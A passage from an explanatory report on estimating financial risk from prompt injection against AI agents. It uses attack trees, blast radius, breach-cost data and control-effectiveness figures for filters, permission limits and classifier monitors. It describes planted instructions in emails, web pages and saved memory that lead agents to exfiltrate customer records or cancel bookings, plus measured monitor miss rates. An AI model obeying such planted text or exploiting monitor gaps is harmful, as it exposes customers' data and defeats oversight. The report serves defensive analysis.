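The average number of successes is the same in every row, so the expected annual loss is always $40,000, but the rows differ in how losses are spread across years. In the last row, the company loses nothing in 199 years out of 200 and $8 million in the other, when all 40 emails succeed. In practice, someone would probably notice after the first few successes and stop the agent, which would reduce both the $8 million loss and the annual average.

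There is some evidence on which row is realistic. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although on average only one in 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 had succeeded. An email that has worked once is therefore far more likely to succeed than a new one. Forty copies of such an email from one attacker would be close to the third row.

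Forty separate attackers would be closer to independent, but attackers copy each other. The paper found 63 nearly identical successful attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a template like this became popular, emails from unrelated people would succeed or fail together. To turn a success rate into the chance of a bad year, the company therefore needs to estimate how many different methods it will face, as well as how many emails.

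### Attack trees in MATRA

The success rates above come from test environments and cover the whole attack path, from planted text to harmful action. Often no test resembles the deployment, so an analyst has to break the path into parts and judge each one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw such paths as a graph. Each arrow leads from one compromised stage to the next and is labelled with the technique used and the conditions it needs. A defence can remove an arrow.

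MATRA, the method of Van hamme and colleagues, uses attack trees. The analyst first maps how data flows through the system and lists what needs protecting. The system's owner then rates the harm if each item is leaked, altered or made unavailable. Each serious outcome becomes the root of a tree. The root branches into objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. Each objective branches into techniques, such as prompt injection. The bottom level contains vectors, the specific ways a technique could work in this system, such as through an attachment to a support email.

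The analyst rates every vector in two steps. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires, each rated low, moderate or high. The fit is high if the attacker has at least the required level, moderate if the attacker is one level short, and low if two levels short. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. A table combines the two into the vector's likelihood:

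| Capability fit | Residual success low | Residual success moderate | Residual success high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The analyst gives each objective the highest likelihood among its vectors, assuming that an attacker will choose the easiest route. The likelihood of the whole attack is the lowest of these values, because the attack fails if any one objective fails. The final risk score combines this likelihood with the impact, and its values equal the product of the two levels if low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3.

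For mistakes that involve no attacker, the analyst replaces capability fit with an inherent likelihood, such as how often the model makes that kind of error.

MATRA does not include how often attacks are attempted. The analyst excludes attackers who have no motive or no means of access, but the ratings, like NIST's, do not distinguish between a few malicious emails a year and thousands.

### The OpenClaw case

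The booking platform in the paper's case study runs OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can execute commands, browse the web, and read and send messages. To steal customer data, a malicious customer with low capability must achieve two objectives, first redirecting the agent and then getting the records out.

Besides email and the image link that loads automatically, the records can leave through a command-line program that sends them to a web address, or through a link that the developer has to click. These are the ratings behind the scores of 9 and 3:

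| Configuration | Redirecting the agent | Easiest way out | Scenario likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | 9 |
| Commands run in a container with no network | High | High | High | 9 |
| Email allow-list and output cleaning added | High | Low | Low | 3 |

The container, a sealed environment for running commands, blocks only the command-line program, because OpenClaw sends email and chat messages from outside the container. The maximum rating across all the ways out stays high until the developer also limits email recipients and cleans links, which reduces every rating to low.

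The drop to 3 depends on how much skill the analyst thinks the last step takes. In the combination table, a low residual likelihood gives a low result only if the capability fit is moderate or low. Redirecting the agent takes only a convincing message. If each way out were as easy, the fit would be high, the likelihood would fall only to moderate, and the risk would be 6.

Two other scenarios concern the same database but need different controls. In the first, a competitor could plant instructions on a web page that make the agent run a huge query and bring the platform down. Limits on queries reduce this risk from 9 to 3. In the second, the agent could cancel paid bookings by mistake. This risk starts at 6, because the model's error has a moderate inherent likelihood, and falls to 3 if the agent can only read the database. However, the agent could then no longer cancel the unpaid bookings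 either. The container helps in neither scenario, because the agent must still reach the database to do its job.

The owner rated impact as high in eight of the study's nine scenarios. Those eight can score only 3, 6 or 9, so their order depends entirely on the likelihood ratings.

### Maximum and minimum compared with probability

MATRA's rules work on levels, but an example with probabilities shows how they can go wrong. Suppose an attack needs two steps, each with a 0.5 probability of success. Taking the minimum gives 0.5. If the steps are independent, the probability that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the minimum is twice the correct value.

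With alternative routes, taking the maximum underestimates the probability of success. If an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.3, the maximum is 0.3, but the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 0.66. In a tree with two required steps and three such routes for each, the errors partly cancel, and the rules give 0.3 when the correct value is about 0.43.

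Both rules are exact only when the steps or routes always succeed or fail together. Otherwise, taking the minimum across required steps can only overestimate the probability, and taking the maximum across alternative routes can only underestimate it. The steps in an injection attack may well be closely related. An agent that has accepted a stranger's instruction to look up records may also accept the instruction to email them. If the agent has a 0.5 chance of accepting the first instruction and then accepts the second 95% of the time, the joint probability is 0.475, and the minimum is a good approximation.

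Alternative routes can be related too. A model that refuses to send customer data anywhere will block all of them at once. But the outgoing channels in the OpenClaw case depend on different software, so assuming that they fail together is less safe. If four independent channels each have a 0.3 chance of working, closing one reduces the chance that at least one works from 0.76 to 0.66, and closing a second reduces it to 0.51. MATRA's score would not change until the developer had dealt with the last one. That is reasonable for an attacker who knows which channel is still open, but it doesn't reflect how closing channels makes the attack harder for someone who knows less.

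Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend a second look at all the feasible vectors together but give no formula for combining them. They also suggest using test results to improve the ratings. An analyst who does this has to check which steps each test covered. If the support agent's 2% comes from tests in which the records reached an outside address, it already includes both redirecting the agent and getting the data out. Multiplying it by a separate probability for the email step would count that step twice.

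## Blast radius: from permissions to losses

Blast radius describes what an agent can reach, while loss magnitude is what one event costs. The support agent's mean loss of $200,000 has been an assumption so far, but an analyst can build a figure like it from the agent's permissions:

1. List the agent's credentials and tools.
2. Trace what each one lets the agent read, change, send or delegate to other agents.
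3. Mark the actions that nobody can undo.
4. Estimate how much the agent could do before someone notices.
5. Put a cost on that amount.

Two published agent scores, AIRQ and AIVSS, use a blast-radius rubric and a set of impact terms instead of a sum of money.

### What the support agent can reach

Suppose the company has 500,000 customers and lets the agent read and change all their records, so that it can correct addresses and cancel orders. The agent can also ask a second agent to pay refunds. The first three steps give this list:

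| Access | What the agent can read | What it can change or send | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | All customer emails | Emails to any address | Sent emails |
| Database login | 500,000 customer records | The same 500,000 records | Loss of data newer than the last backup |
| Refund agent | Refund status | Refund requests | Refunds that customers have withdrawn |

The list has to cover everything the credentials permit. If the database login allows deletion, deletion is within the blast radius even if the agent's instructions forbid it, because an attacker who redirects the agent still gets that access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take.

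The reversibility of read access is easy to misjudge. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing agents at banks, gives each tool a severity weight of 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 2.5 if it makes reversible writes and 5 if it makes irreversible writes, such as wire transfers. These weights make sense for damage to the bank's own systems, but they understate the severity of data theft. Once the support agent has emailed customer records to a criminal, the company cannot get them back. The analyst therefore has to consider read access together with the agent's ways of sending data out.

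### Two versions of the support agent

The fourth step depends on how fast the agent works and how long it takes someone to notice:

> Records exposed = records per hour × hours until someone stops the agent, up to the number within reach

If a hijacked agent emails out 1,000 records an hour and someone stops it after five hours, it exposes 5,000 records, or 1% of those it can reach. We assume the original $200,000 is the mean loss for a leak of this size, made up of $80,000 in direct costs plus a 30% chance of $400,000 in claims and fines.

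Write access adds repair costs, because an attacker could have the agent overwrite data such as customers' addresses. Restoring the addresses from a nightly backup might cost the company $10,000 in staff time. If this happens once in ten years, it adds $1,000 a year to the expected loss. Without a backup, staff might spend an hour on each of 5,000 damaged records, which would cost $150,000 at $30 an hour.

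Now restrict the agent to read-only access to one customer at a time, the one whose email it is answering. All the inputs below are assumptions:

| | Read-write, all customers | Read-only, one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Records within reach | 500,000 | 1 |
| Records exposed in a leak | 5,000 | 1 |
| Mean loss per leak | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Leaks a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected annual loss from leaks | $40,000 | $1,000 |
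| Expected annual loss from tampering | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total | $41,000 | $1,000 |

The table leaves out the refund agent and probably overstates the risk of the restricted version. An attacker who writes from their own account would receive only their own record, so a leak now requires a forged or stolen customer address. The restricted agent can no longer correct addresses or cancel orders.

This works only if ordinary software, rather than the model, selects the customer. If the model can put any customer number into a query, an attacker can tell it to go through the customers one after another. At one lookup a second, the agent would read 3,600 records an hour, so a limit of one record per query would barely slow the theft.

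### How breach costs grow with size

Analysts often estimate the cost of exposed records by multiplying the number of records by a fixed amount. The FAIR Institute's estimate of $75 million for 500,000 records uses this method, at $150 per record. That estimate is probably far too high, even for an incident that exposes every record, because costs grow much more slowly than the number of records.

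Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, examined 2,983 data breaches from a commercial database of cyber losses. They sorted the costs into FAIR's categories and fitted a separate equation to each. Leaving out factors such as the company's revenue, the equation is:

> ln(cost) = a + b × ln(records)

The paper's estimates of b are about 0.5 for direct response costs, 0.25 for secondary costs such as lawsuits, and 0.2 for fines. If b were 1, costs would rise in proportion to the number of records. At 0.5, a breach with 100 times as many records costs only 10 times as much to respond to. Some of the work, such as finding and fixing the security flaw, is about the same regardless of how many records leaked.

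In the paper's own examples, the cost per record varies too widely for a fixed price to mean much. Anthem, a health insurer, had costs of $412 million after a breach of 82 million records, or about $5 a record. The University of Rochester Medical Center paid $3 million over 537 records, or about $5,600 each. Small breaches can also have a low cost per record. Quest Diagnostics paid $195,000 over 34,000 records, or less than $6 each.

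The published coefficients also allow a rough check of the FAIR Institute's $75 million figure. For a North American company with $100 million in revenue that loses 500,000 personal records to an outside attacker, they give about $1.43 million in direct costs, $0.83 million in fines and $1.42 million in other secondary costs. Even if all three occur, the total is about $3.7 million, a twentieth of the FAIR Institute's figure.

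This estimate is very uncertain. The direct-cost equation is based on only about 115 breaches, and half of its predictions for breaches held back for testing were wrong by more than a factor of five. Equations of this kind also estimate a typical cost, which is lower than the mean. Still, a fixed price does badly even on breaches of the size it is meant to cover. *Exaggeration per record*, by the research firm Cyentia Institute, tested one on such breaches and found a 74% chance that the estimate would miss by at least 100% of its own value, and a 37% chance that it would miss by at least 1,000%.

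Even so, Theriot and Gowan found that the number of records was the best single predictor of cost, as long as it was used in an equation where costs grow more slowly than the number of records.

### Why equal permissions can lead to unequal losses

Two agents with the same credentials can have very different expected losses. In the next table, the support agent still has access to 500,000 customers and 0.2 leaks a year, and only its speed or the time until someone stops it changes. Direct costs grow with b = 0.5, and claims and fines with b = 0.25. The chance of claims and fines stays at 30%, since the number of records barely affected it in the paper's data.

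| Speed and detection | Records exposed | Mean loss per leak | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, stopped after 30 minutes | 500 | $93,000 | $19,000 |
| 1,000 an hour, stopped after 5 hours | 5,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 10,000 an hour, stopped after 5 hours | 50,000 | $466,000 | $93,000 |
| 1,000 an hour, stopped after three weeks | 500,000 | $1.18 million | $236,000 |

From the first row to the last, the number of exposed records rises a thousandfold, but the loss rises only about thirteenfold. Faster detection therefore saves less than it would if every record cost the same amount. For other kinds of harm, the loss can grow in proportion to time. An agent that pays out fraudulent $100 refunds at a steady rate loses twice as much in two hours as in one.

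Ending the session does not always stop the attack. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar distinguishes an injection that disappears with the session from one that is saved in the agent's memory. Saved instructions take effect again each time the agent loads them, so the exposure lasts until someone finds and deletes the planted entry.

Losses also depend on the kind of data exposed. In Theriot and Gowan's data, breaches of health records were about twice as likely to lead to fines. Payment card data nearly tripled the odds of secondary costs, which include replacing the cards. A clinic would therefore have more to lose than a garden centre, even if their agents had identical tools and worked at the same speed.

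### Typical losses and mean losses

Losses from cyber incidents are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are fairly small and a few are enormous. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the median reported loss from 2015 to 2024 was $603,000. The mean was $14 million, 23 times as much, and 5% of incidents cost more than $32 million.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, shows how the mean gets so far from the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then:

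> Mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

The institute's median and its $32 million threshold imply a σ of about 2.4. The mean is then $11 million, about 18 times the median, and only about one incident in nine would cost more.

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) shows the same skew in US cyber insurance claims. Half of the paid claims were above $83,000, the top 10% were above $920,000 and the top 2.5% were above $5 million. Verizon chose not to publish the average but says it is seven figures. The typical loss is lower than in the Cyentia data partly because the two cover different incidents. Cyentia uses publicly known incidents, while Verizon counts what insurers paid or set aside plus the deductible, which leaves out uninsured losses such as damage to reputation.

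The global average cost of a data breach is now $4.99 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. IBM (2026) bases its report on 602 organisations that had a breach, which may be very different from a small company that uses this average as its loss magnitude. For companies with less than $100 million in revenue, Cyentia Institute gives a median loss of $357,000, with 5% of losses above $9.1 million.

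The formula for expected annual loss needs the mean, so a company cannot substitute the median. Suppose 95 out of 100 incidents with the support agent cost $50,000 each and the other five cost $3.05 million each. The mean is $200,000, although no incident costs close to that, and the five large ones account for 76% of the total. A company that has had ten incidents has a 60% chance of having seen no large one. In that case it would estimate its mean loss at $50,000, a quarter of the true value.

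Using a worst case as the loss per leak causes the opposite error. If the company multiplied 0.2 leaks a year by $75 million, its expected loss would be $15 million a year, 375 times the original $40,000. A worst case is still useful for deciding how much insurance to buy or whether the company could survive one, but it should be a separate number with its own, much lower frequency.

### Spread through connected agents

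The support agent has no access to the payment system, but it can send requests to an agent that does. An attacker who controls the first agent may be able to get money out through the second, so delegation extends the blast radius.

Narayanan and Nagaraj map such connections by drawing a company's agents as a graph, with an arrow from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. When an agent fails a behavioural test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it. They prove that the blast radius of a failure, meaning the set of blocked agents, is exactly this downstream set. But this follows from the blocking rule, so it doesn't show how far a real compromise would spread.

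The paper's simulation does not supply that evidence either. It has 17 invented bank agents with 15 connections, but no language model and no attack. The simulation forces a trading agent to fail, and the rule blocks the six agents downstream while the other ten keep working. A monitor for unusual reasoning also flags the failed agent and the six blocked ones, but the simulation had inserted artificial drift into exactly those seven.

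The graph is therefore better for listing which agents to check than for estimating losses. To estimate losses, the analyst would also need the probability that a compromise passes along each arrow, which the paper does not provide. Of the six blocked agents, two are one arrow away from the trading agent, three are two arrows away and one is three arrows away. If each arrow independently passes the compromise on 30% of the time, the expected number of affected agents is 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3² + 0.3³, or about 0.9. At 90% per arrow, it is about 5, although the blast radius is six agents in both cases.

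The direction of the arrows also matters. If the support agent calls the refund agent as a tool, the arrow runs from the refund agent to the support agent, because bad output would travel that way. A malicious refund request travels in the other direction, so an analyst who followed only the tool arrow would omit the refund agent from the support agent's blast radius, even though it is the one that can pay out money. McKerchar adds that instructions can spread through a shared database or memory to any agent that reads it, so shared storage needs its own place on the map.

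Data on ordinary networks suggests that trusted connections deserve this attention. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) covers the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. Because these incidents were chosen for their size, a company can't use them to estimate how often a compromise spreads.

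### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent with three permissions, which Willison (2025) lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content and receives the private data through the external channel. Willison describes a GitHub connector that provided all three permissions in one tool. It could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

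Because theft by this route needs all three, removing any one brings its frequency to zero, however strong the other two are. The support agent could lose each of them in turn:

| What the company removes | What the agent still does | What happens to data theft by injection |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Answers general questions from public help pages | The agent has no records to steal |
| Untrusted content | Works only on text that employees write | Outsiders cannot plant instructions, but the agent can't read customers' emails |
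| External communication | Drafts replies for employees to send | Records stay inside unless an employee sends them |

Willison lists more than a dozen products with this flaw and says that the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the routes by which data could leave. This is hard because images and links can also carry data out, as in the OpenClaw case.

Removing only some of an agent's permissions may not reduce the possible loss at all. Suppose the company allows the support agent to email only the customer who wrote to it. This stops an attack that sends records to another address, but an attacker who poses as a customer can ask for other people's records in the reply. The company would also have to limit the agent to that customer's record, as in the restricted version above.

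Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the FAIR Institute uses to identify risk scenarios, is similar to Willison's trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, because its third property includes changing things as well as communicating externally. An agent that reads customers' emails and can cancel bookings, but cannot send anything out, lacks one part of the trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties, and an attacker could use it to cancel every booking.

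A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any two of the properties "Safe", which is too strong. The rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection, so an agent that reads no untrusted content can comply with it and still cancel paid bookings by mistake. Memory can also undermine the limit of two per session. An agent might save instructions from a malicious email in one session, then act on them in a later session when it can access customer records and send email. If the company counts the saved memory as trusted, each session has only two of the properties. Counting the properties across all sessions that share memory is safer.

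## Control effectiveness: what a control stops, and how often it works

So far, we have assumed that the support agent's controls stop 75% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. An analyst can estimate this figure by splitting it into three parts. Coverage is the share of attacks that arrive by a route the control guards. Reliability is the share of time in which the control operates as intended. Efficacy is the share of attacks the control stops when it guards their route and is operating as intended. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), the standard on how controls change the factors in the FAIR tree, uses the same three attributes but calls efficacy "capability".

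### One percentage from three

Suppose the company's only control is a filter that looks for planted instructions in emails. It can read message bodies and most types of attachment, which carry 90% of the attacks. It works properly 95% of the time, and it catches 80% of the attacks it scans:

> Control effectiveness = 90% × 95% × 80% = 68%

The agent would then have about 0.25 loss events a year instead of 0.2, and an expected loss of about $51,000. An analyst who treated the 80% test result as the control's overall effectiveness would estimate $32,000.

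Coverage has to be measured as a share of attacks rather than routes. If the filter guards nine routes out of ten but half of the attacks use the tenth, coverage is 50%. The multiplication also assumes that outages are independent of attacks. If the filter fails under heavy traffic and attacks arrive in bursts of email, far more than 5% of the attacks could arrive while it is down.

In *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, the FAIR Institute calculates reliability from the number of times a control becomes faulty in a year (F) and the number of days each fault lasts (D):

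> Reliability = (1 − F/365)^D

The institute's example is a firewall that protects a web application. The firewall becomes faulty twice a year, and the company checks it every 90 days, so a fault lasts 45 days on average. That gives a reliability of 78%. The institute assumes that the firewall stops everything when it works and nothing when it doesn't, so the annual chance of a $10 million breach falls from 10% to about 2%. With weekly checks, a fault would last about 3.5 days and the chance would be 0.2%. But the institute concedes that skilled attackers can get past a working firewall. If the firewall's efficacy were 80%, checking it weekly instead of every 90 days would only reduce the chance of a breach from 3.8% to 2.2%.

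Published tests of auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, are detailed enough to separate coverage from efficacy. In auto mode, a language model called the classifier blocks actions it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions never reach the classifier, including file reads and edits inside the project folder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with routine requests, such as cancelling a job, that varied in how specific they were. The published counts imply that the agent attempted 142 actions that the system should have blocked. Of these, 91 reached the classifier, which blocked 27. Coverage was 64% and efficacy 30%, for a combined effectiveness of 19%.

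Efficacy also depends on the test, much as attack success rates do:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands from a study with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases from Anthropic's own staff | 17% |
| 91 actions from the outside test | 70% |

Anthropic ran or commissioned the first three tests. It has kept revising the classifier, so some of the spread in results may come from testing different versions. The 17% is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. In the outside test, another AI model did most of the labelling, with some human checks.

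### Which term each control changes

FAIR-CAM sorts controls by function. Some change the frequency or size of losses directly, and each of these belongs to a particular term in the formula. Others, which the standard calls variance management controls, keep the first group working. A third group supports people's decisions through policies, training and risk analysis. For the support agent, the first two groups could look like this:

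| Control | FAIR-CAM function | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that deletes malicious emails before the agent reads them | Avoidance | Attempts a year |
| Warning that the company reports misuse to the police | Deterrence | Attempts a year |
| Limit on who may receive the agent's emails | Resistance | Success rate |
| Alarm for mass lookups, with staff who can stop the agent | Detection and response | Loss per event |
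| Daily test of the limit on recipients | Variance management | Reliability of that limit |

The daily test stops no attacks by itself. If an analyst gave it an effectiveness of 50% and multiplied the loss by 0.5, the score would show a benefit that doesn't exist. The test means that a fault in the limit on recipients lasts a day at most, so the analyst should account for the test when entering how long such faults last.

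An alarm needs a different calculation because it reduces the loss only if the system records the activity, someone or something reviews the record and recognises the theft, and staff then stop the agent. The FAIR Institute calls this an AND relationship. Suppose the log captures 95% of thefts and the alarm recognises 80% of those, so the company detects 76%. Staff then stop the agent after 30 minutes instead of five hours, which reduces the loss from $200,000 to $93,000 on the earlier figures. The mean loss is 0.76 × $93,000 + 0.24 × $200,000, or about $119,000, so an alarm that detects 76% of thefts reduces the loss per event by only 41%. If nobody looked at the alerts until the next morning, the alarm might not reduce the loss at all.

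FAIR-CAM helps an analyst decide where a number belongs but supplies few numbers. The FAIR Institute acknowledges that data on some functions is hard to find and suggests using expert estimates in the meantime. *Control Physiology*, which presents a computer simulation of the model, describes FAIR-CAM as having "so far remained theoretical". Wan, in *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, applies it to agents that approve consumer credit but reports no measurements. He also points out that no fixed rule determines when an agent's autonomous decision counts as a fault. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an agent should have approved a loan, whereas a firewall with the wrong settings is plainly faulty.

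### Crediting a control twice

The spam filter in the earlier example deletes half of 80 malicious emails a year. At a 2% success rate and $200,000 per event, the expected annual loss is $320,000 without the filter and $160,000 with it. If an analyst counts attempts in the agent's inbox, where only 40 malicious emails arrive, and then applies a control effectiveness of 50%, the analyst has counted the filter twice and gets $80,000, half the true figure.

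The error grows with the strength of the control. If a control stops a fraction e of attacks, crediting it twice understates the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − e). That is a factor of 2 for the spam filter, 5 for a control that stops 80% of attacks, and 20 for one that stops 95%.

An analyst can easily make the mistake of entering one control's effect under two functions, because a control's function can depend on the viewpoint. The FAIR Institute gives the example of anti-malware software at the edge of a network. The software counts as avoidance for the computers inside because it keeps malware from reaching them, but it also resists attacks.

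Some products have two separate effects. An email filter might delete some attacks and raise an alarm about others it lets through. The score can include both effects, as long as the analyst measures the alarm's effect only on the attacks that the filter didn't delete.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

If each of three controls stops 80% of attacks, multiplying their miss rates gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, so 0.8% of attacks get through. This is correct only if the controls fail independently. If all three miss the same attacks, 20% get through, and the second and third controls add nothing. For the support agent without its original controls, the possibilities include:

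| How the three controls fail | Attacks that get through | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | $1,280 |
| Two miss the same attacks, the third is independent | 4% | $6,400 |
| One attack in ten beats all three, otherwise independently | 10.1% | $16,200 |
| All three miss the same attacks | 20% | $32,000 |

In the third row, each control still stops 80% of attacks, and the controls fail independently for nine attacks out of ten. The remaining 10% of attacks get past every control, and adding more controls with the same weakness wouldn't reduce that share. Three filters built on similar language models could easily have this problem, since text that gets past one may get past the others.

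Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares two controls, human approval and a classifier, against the same attacks. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one ordinary approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

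These counts can be used to test whether the two controls fail independently. The classifier missed 116 commands. If the failures were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those (13.6%). They caught only 6 (5%), so they did worse on the commands the classifier missed. The effect on the total is small because the testers caught so few commands overall. Together, the two controls missed 10.4% of commands, compared with 9.5% if their failures had been independent. An overlap like this would matter much more with two strong controls.

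A second check can make a system miss more dangerous actions if the system blocks an action only when both checks object. Auto mode's two-stage classifier works this way. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions, while the two stages together missed 17%. In return, the share of harmless actions blocked fell from 8.5% to 0.4%. An analyst who knew only that the classifier had two stages and multiplied their miss rates would wrongly conclude that the second stage reduces misses.

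Designers can try to make failures more independent. Auto mode, for example, has a separate probe that scans incoming content for planted instructions. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not that content, so text that gets past the probe can't mislead the classifier directly. Anthropic says that the two layers "compound", which is plausible, but the article gives no joint miss rate.

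### RATION and the meaning of one figure

*RATION* tests a system that limits what an agent may do and tracks how much it has done. Before each task, a language model turns the user's request into rules, such as who may receive an email, how much money one payment may move, and how many emails the agent may send in total. The system adds rules based on records of similar tasks. It allows only the tools those tasks used, and it sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, it sets each threshold at a level that 95% of the past runs stayed below.

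Ordinary software then checks every tool call and blocks any that break a rule from the request or use a tool outside the list. If the agent passes a threshold, the software holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. The running totals are meant to catch attacks in which every step is permitted. For example, planted text could make an agent restart a service so often that it stays down, even though each restart is allowed.

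The paper reports results on four benchmarks, with 95% intervals:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with the system | Effectiveness | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% ± 2.0 | 16.5% ± 1.4 | 57% | 80.7% before, 80.4% after |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% ± 3.7 | 1.4% ± 1.0 | 97% | 68.3% before, 63.3% after |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% ± 3.2 | 0.0% ± 0.1 | over 99% | 86.0% before, 83.6% after |
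| ASB | 46.8% ± 4.9 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | about 100% | 77.8% before, 80.0% after |

The drop in completed tasks looks small, but the intervals on AgentDyn are about 12 points either way, so the 5-point drop there could be due to chance, or the true drop could be larger. None of the 13 other defences compared with the system had both a lower attack success rate and more completed tasks under attack on any benchmark.

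The effectiveness figures differ partly because the tests differ. DTap covers 14 fields of work and uses an automated attacker that writes attacks instead of filling in templates. The team also used a newer model for DTap (GPT-5.4) than for the other three tests (GPT-4.1). Results also vary within DTap. In telecom, attack success fell 85%, from 42.3% to 6.4%, so the reduction must have been below 57% in some other fields.

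If this system were the support agent's only control, the expected loss would be about $68,000 using the DTap figure and $4,200 using the AgentDyn figure. The intervals don't reflect this gap. Treating the two DTap rates as independent gives an effectiveness interval of roughly 53% to 61%.

A single effectiveness figure can therefore describe a control's average reduction for a given model, set of tasks and set of attacks. The 57% is a reasonable starting point for an agent whose work and attackers resemble those in DTap. It does not measure reliability, because the control was running in every test, so a company that expects the control to be running 95% of the time would use 54%. AIVSS's mitigation factor and AIRQ's defence score also express controls as a single number, so they need to be reported with the same details of model, tasks and attacks. Any such figure is also temporary, because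 defences reported as strong have later failed against adaptive attackers.

The paper also shows how to measure layers without assuming independence. On AgentDyn, the team switched on one group of rules at a time:

| Rules switched on | Attack success | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 58% |
| Limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 59% |
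| List of allowed tools | 5.9% | 35% |
| Thresholds from past tasks | 1.4% | 76% |

Each percentage in the last column applies only to the attacks that got past the earlier rules, so multiplying the remaining fractions gives the fraction that gets past all of them. The percentages are specific to this order of rules and this benchmark. In DTap's telecom tests, the final group of rules stopped no further attacks.

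### Filters compared with limits on permissions

The comparison in *RATION* includes three filters, which look for planted instructions in incoming text, and three defences that restrict which tools an agent may use or how it may use them:

| Defence | Type | Attack success, DTap | Tasks completed, DTap | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 38.7% | 80.7% | 62.5% | 86.0% |
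| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 38.1% | 80.0% | 36.1% | 85.4% |
| PI Detector | Filter | 26.3% | 56.3% | 9.0% | 50.5% |
| DataSentinel | Filter | 21.6% | 45.1% | 19.8% | 52.7% |
| Progent | Permissions | 31.1% | 77.1% | 7.1% | 80.9% |
| DRIFT | Permissions | 29.2% | 67.5% | 9.2% | 73.1% |
| Tool Filter | Permissions | 11.2% | 29.0% | 3.4% | 34.5% |

On AgentDojo, permission limits did clearly better than filters. Progent stopped 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and lowered task completion by about 5 points, whereas the filters that stopped a large share of attacks also prevented much of the ordinary work. The difference was less clear on DTap, where Progent stopped only 20% of attacks and Prompt Guard 2 had almost no effect. Tool Filter stopped 71%, but the agent then completed only 29% of its tasks. A company would have to count that lost work as a cost of the control.

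The two types also fail in different ways. The uncertain part of a filter is its efficacy, because it has to recognise attacks in text it has never seen. A permission limit doesn't have to recognise attacks, and the FAIR Institute describes access privileges as 100% effective when set correctly and 0% effective when not. The uncertainty is then in reliability and coverage. In the OpenClaw case, for example, the container closed one way out and left the others open. A permission limit also can't stop an attack that needs only the actions the task requires.

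*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Planted instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice data into a report file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks normal. Many systems leave such requests to a person to approve or refuse.

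### How much human approval stops

*Belief at Risk* uses an approval step that is 80% effective as an example, but several teams have now measured reviewers' decisions. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt, which briefly describes the next action. They approved 24.2% with the best interface, which shows the user's original restriction and explains what the action would do in light of earlier steps.

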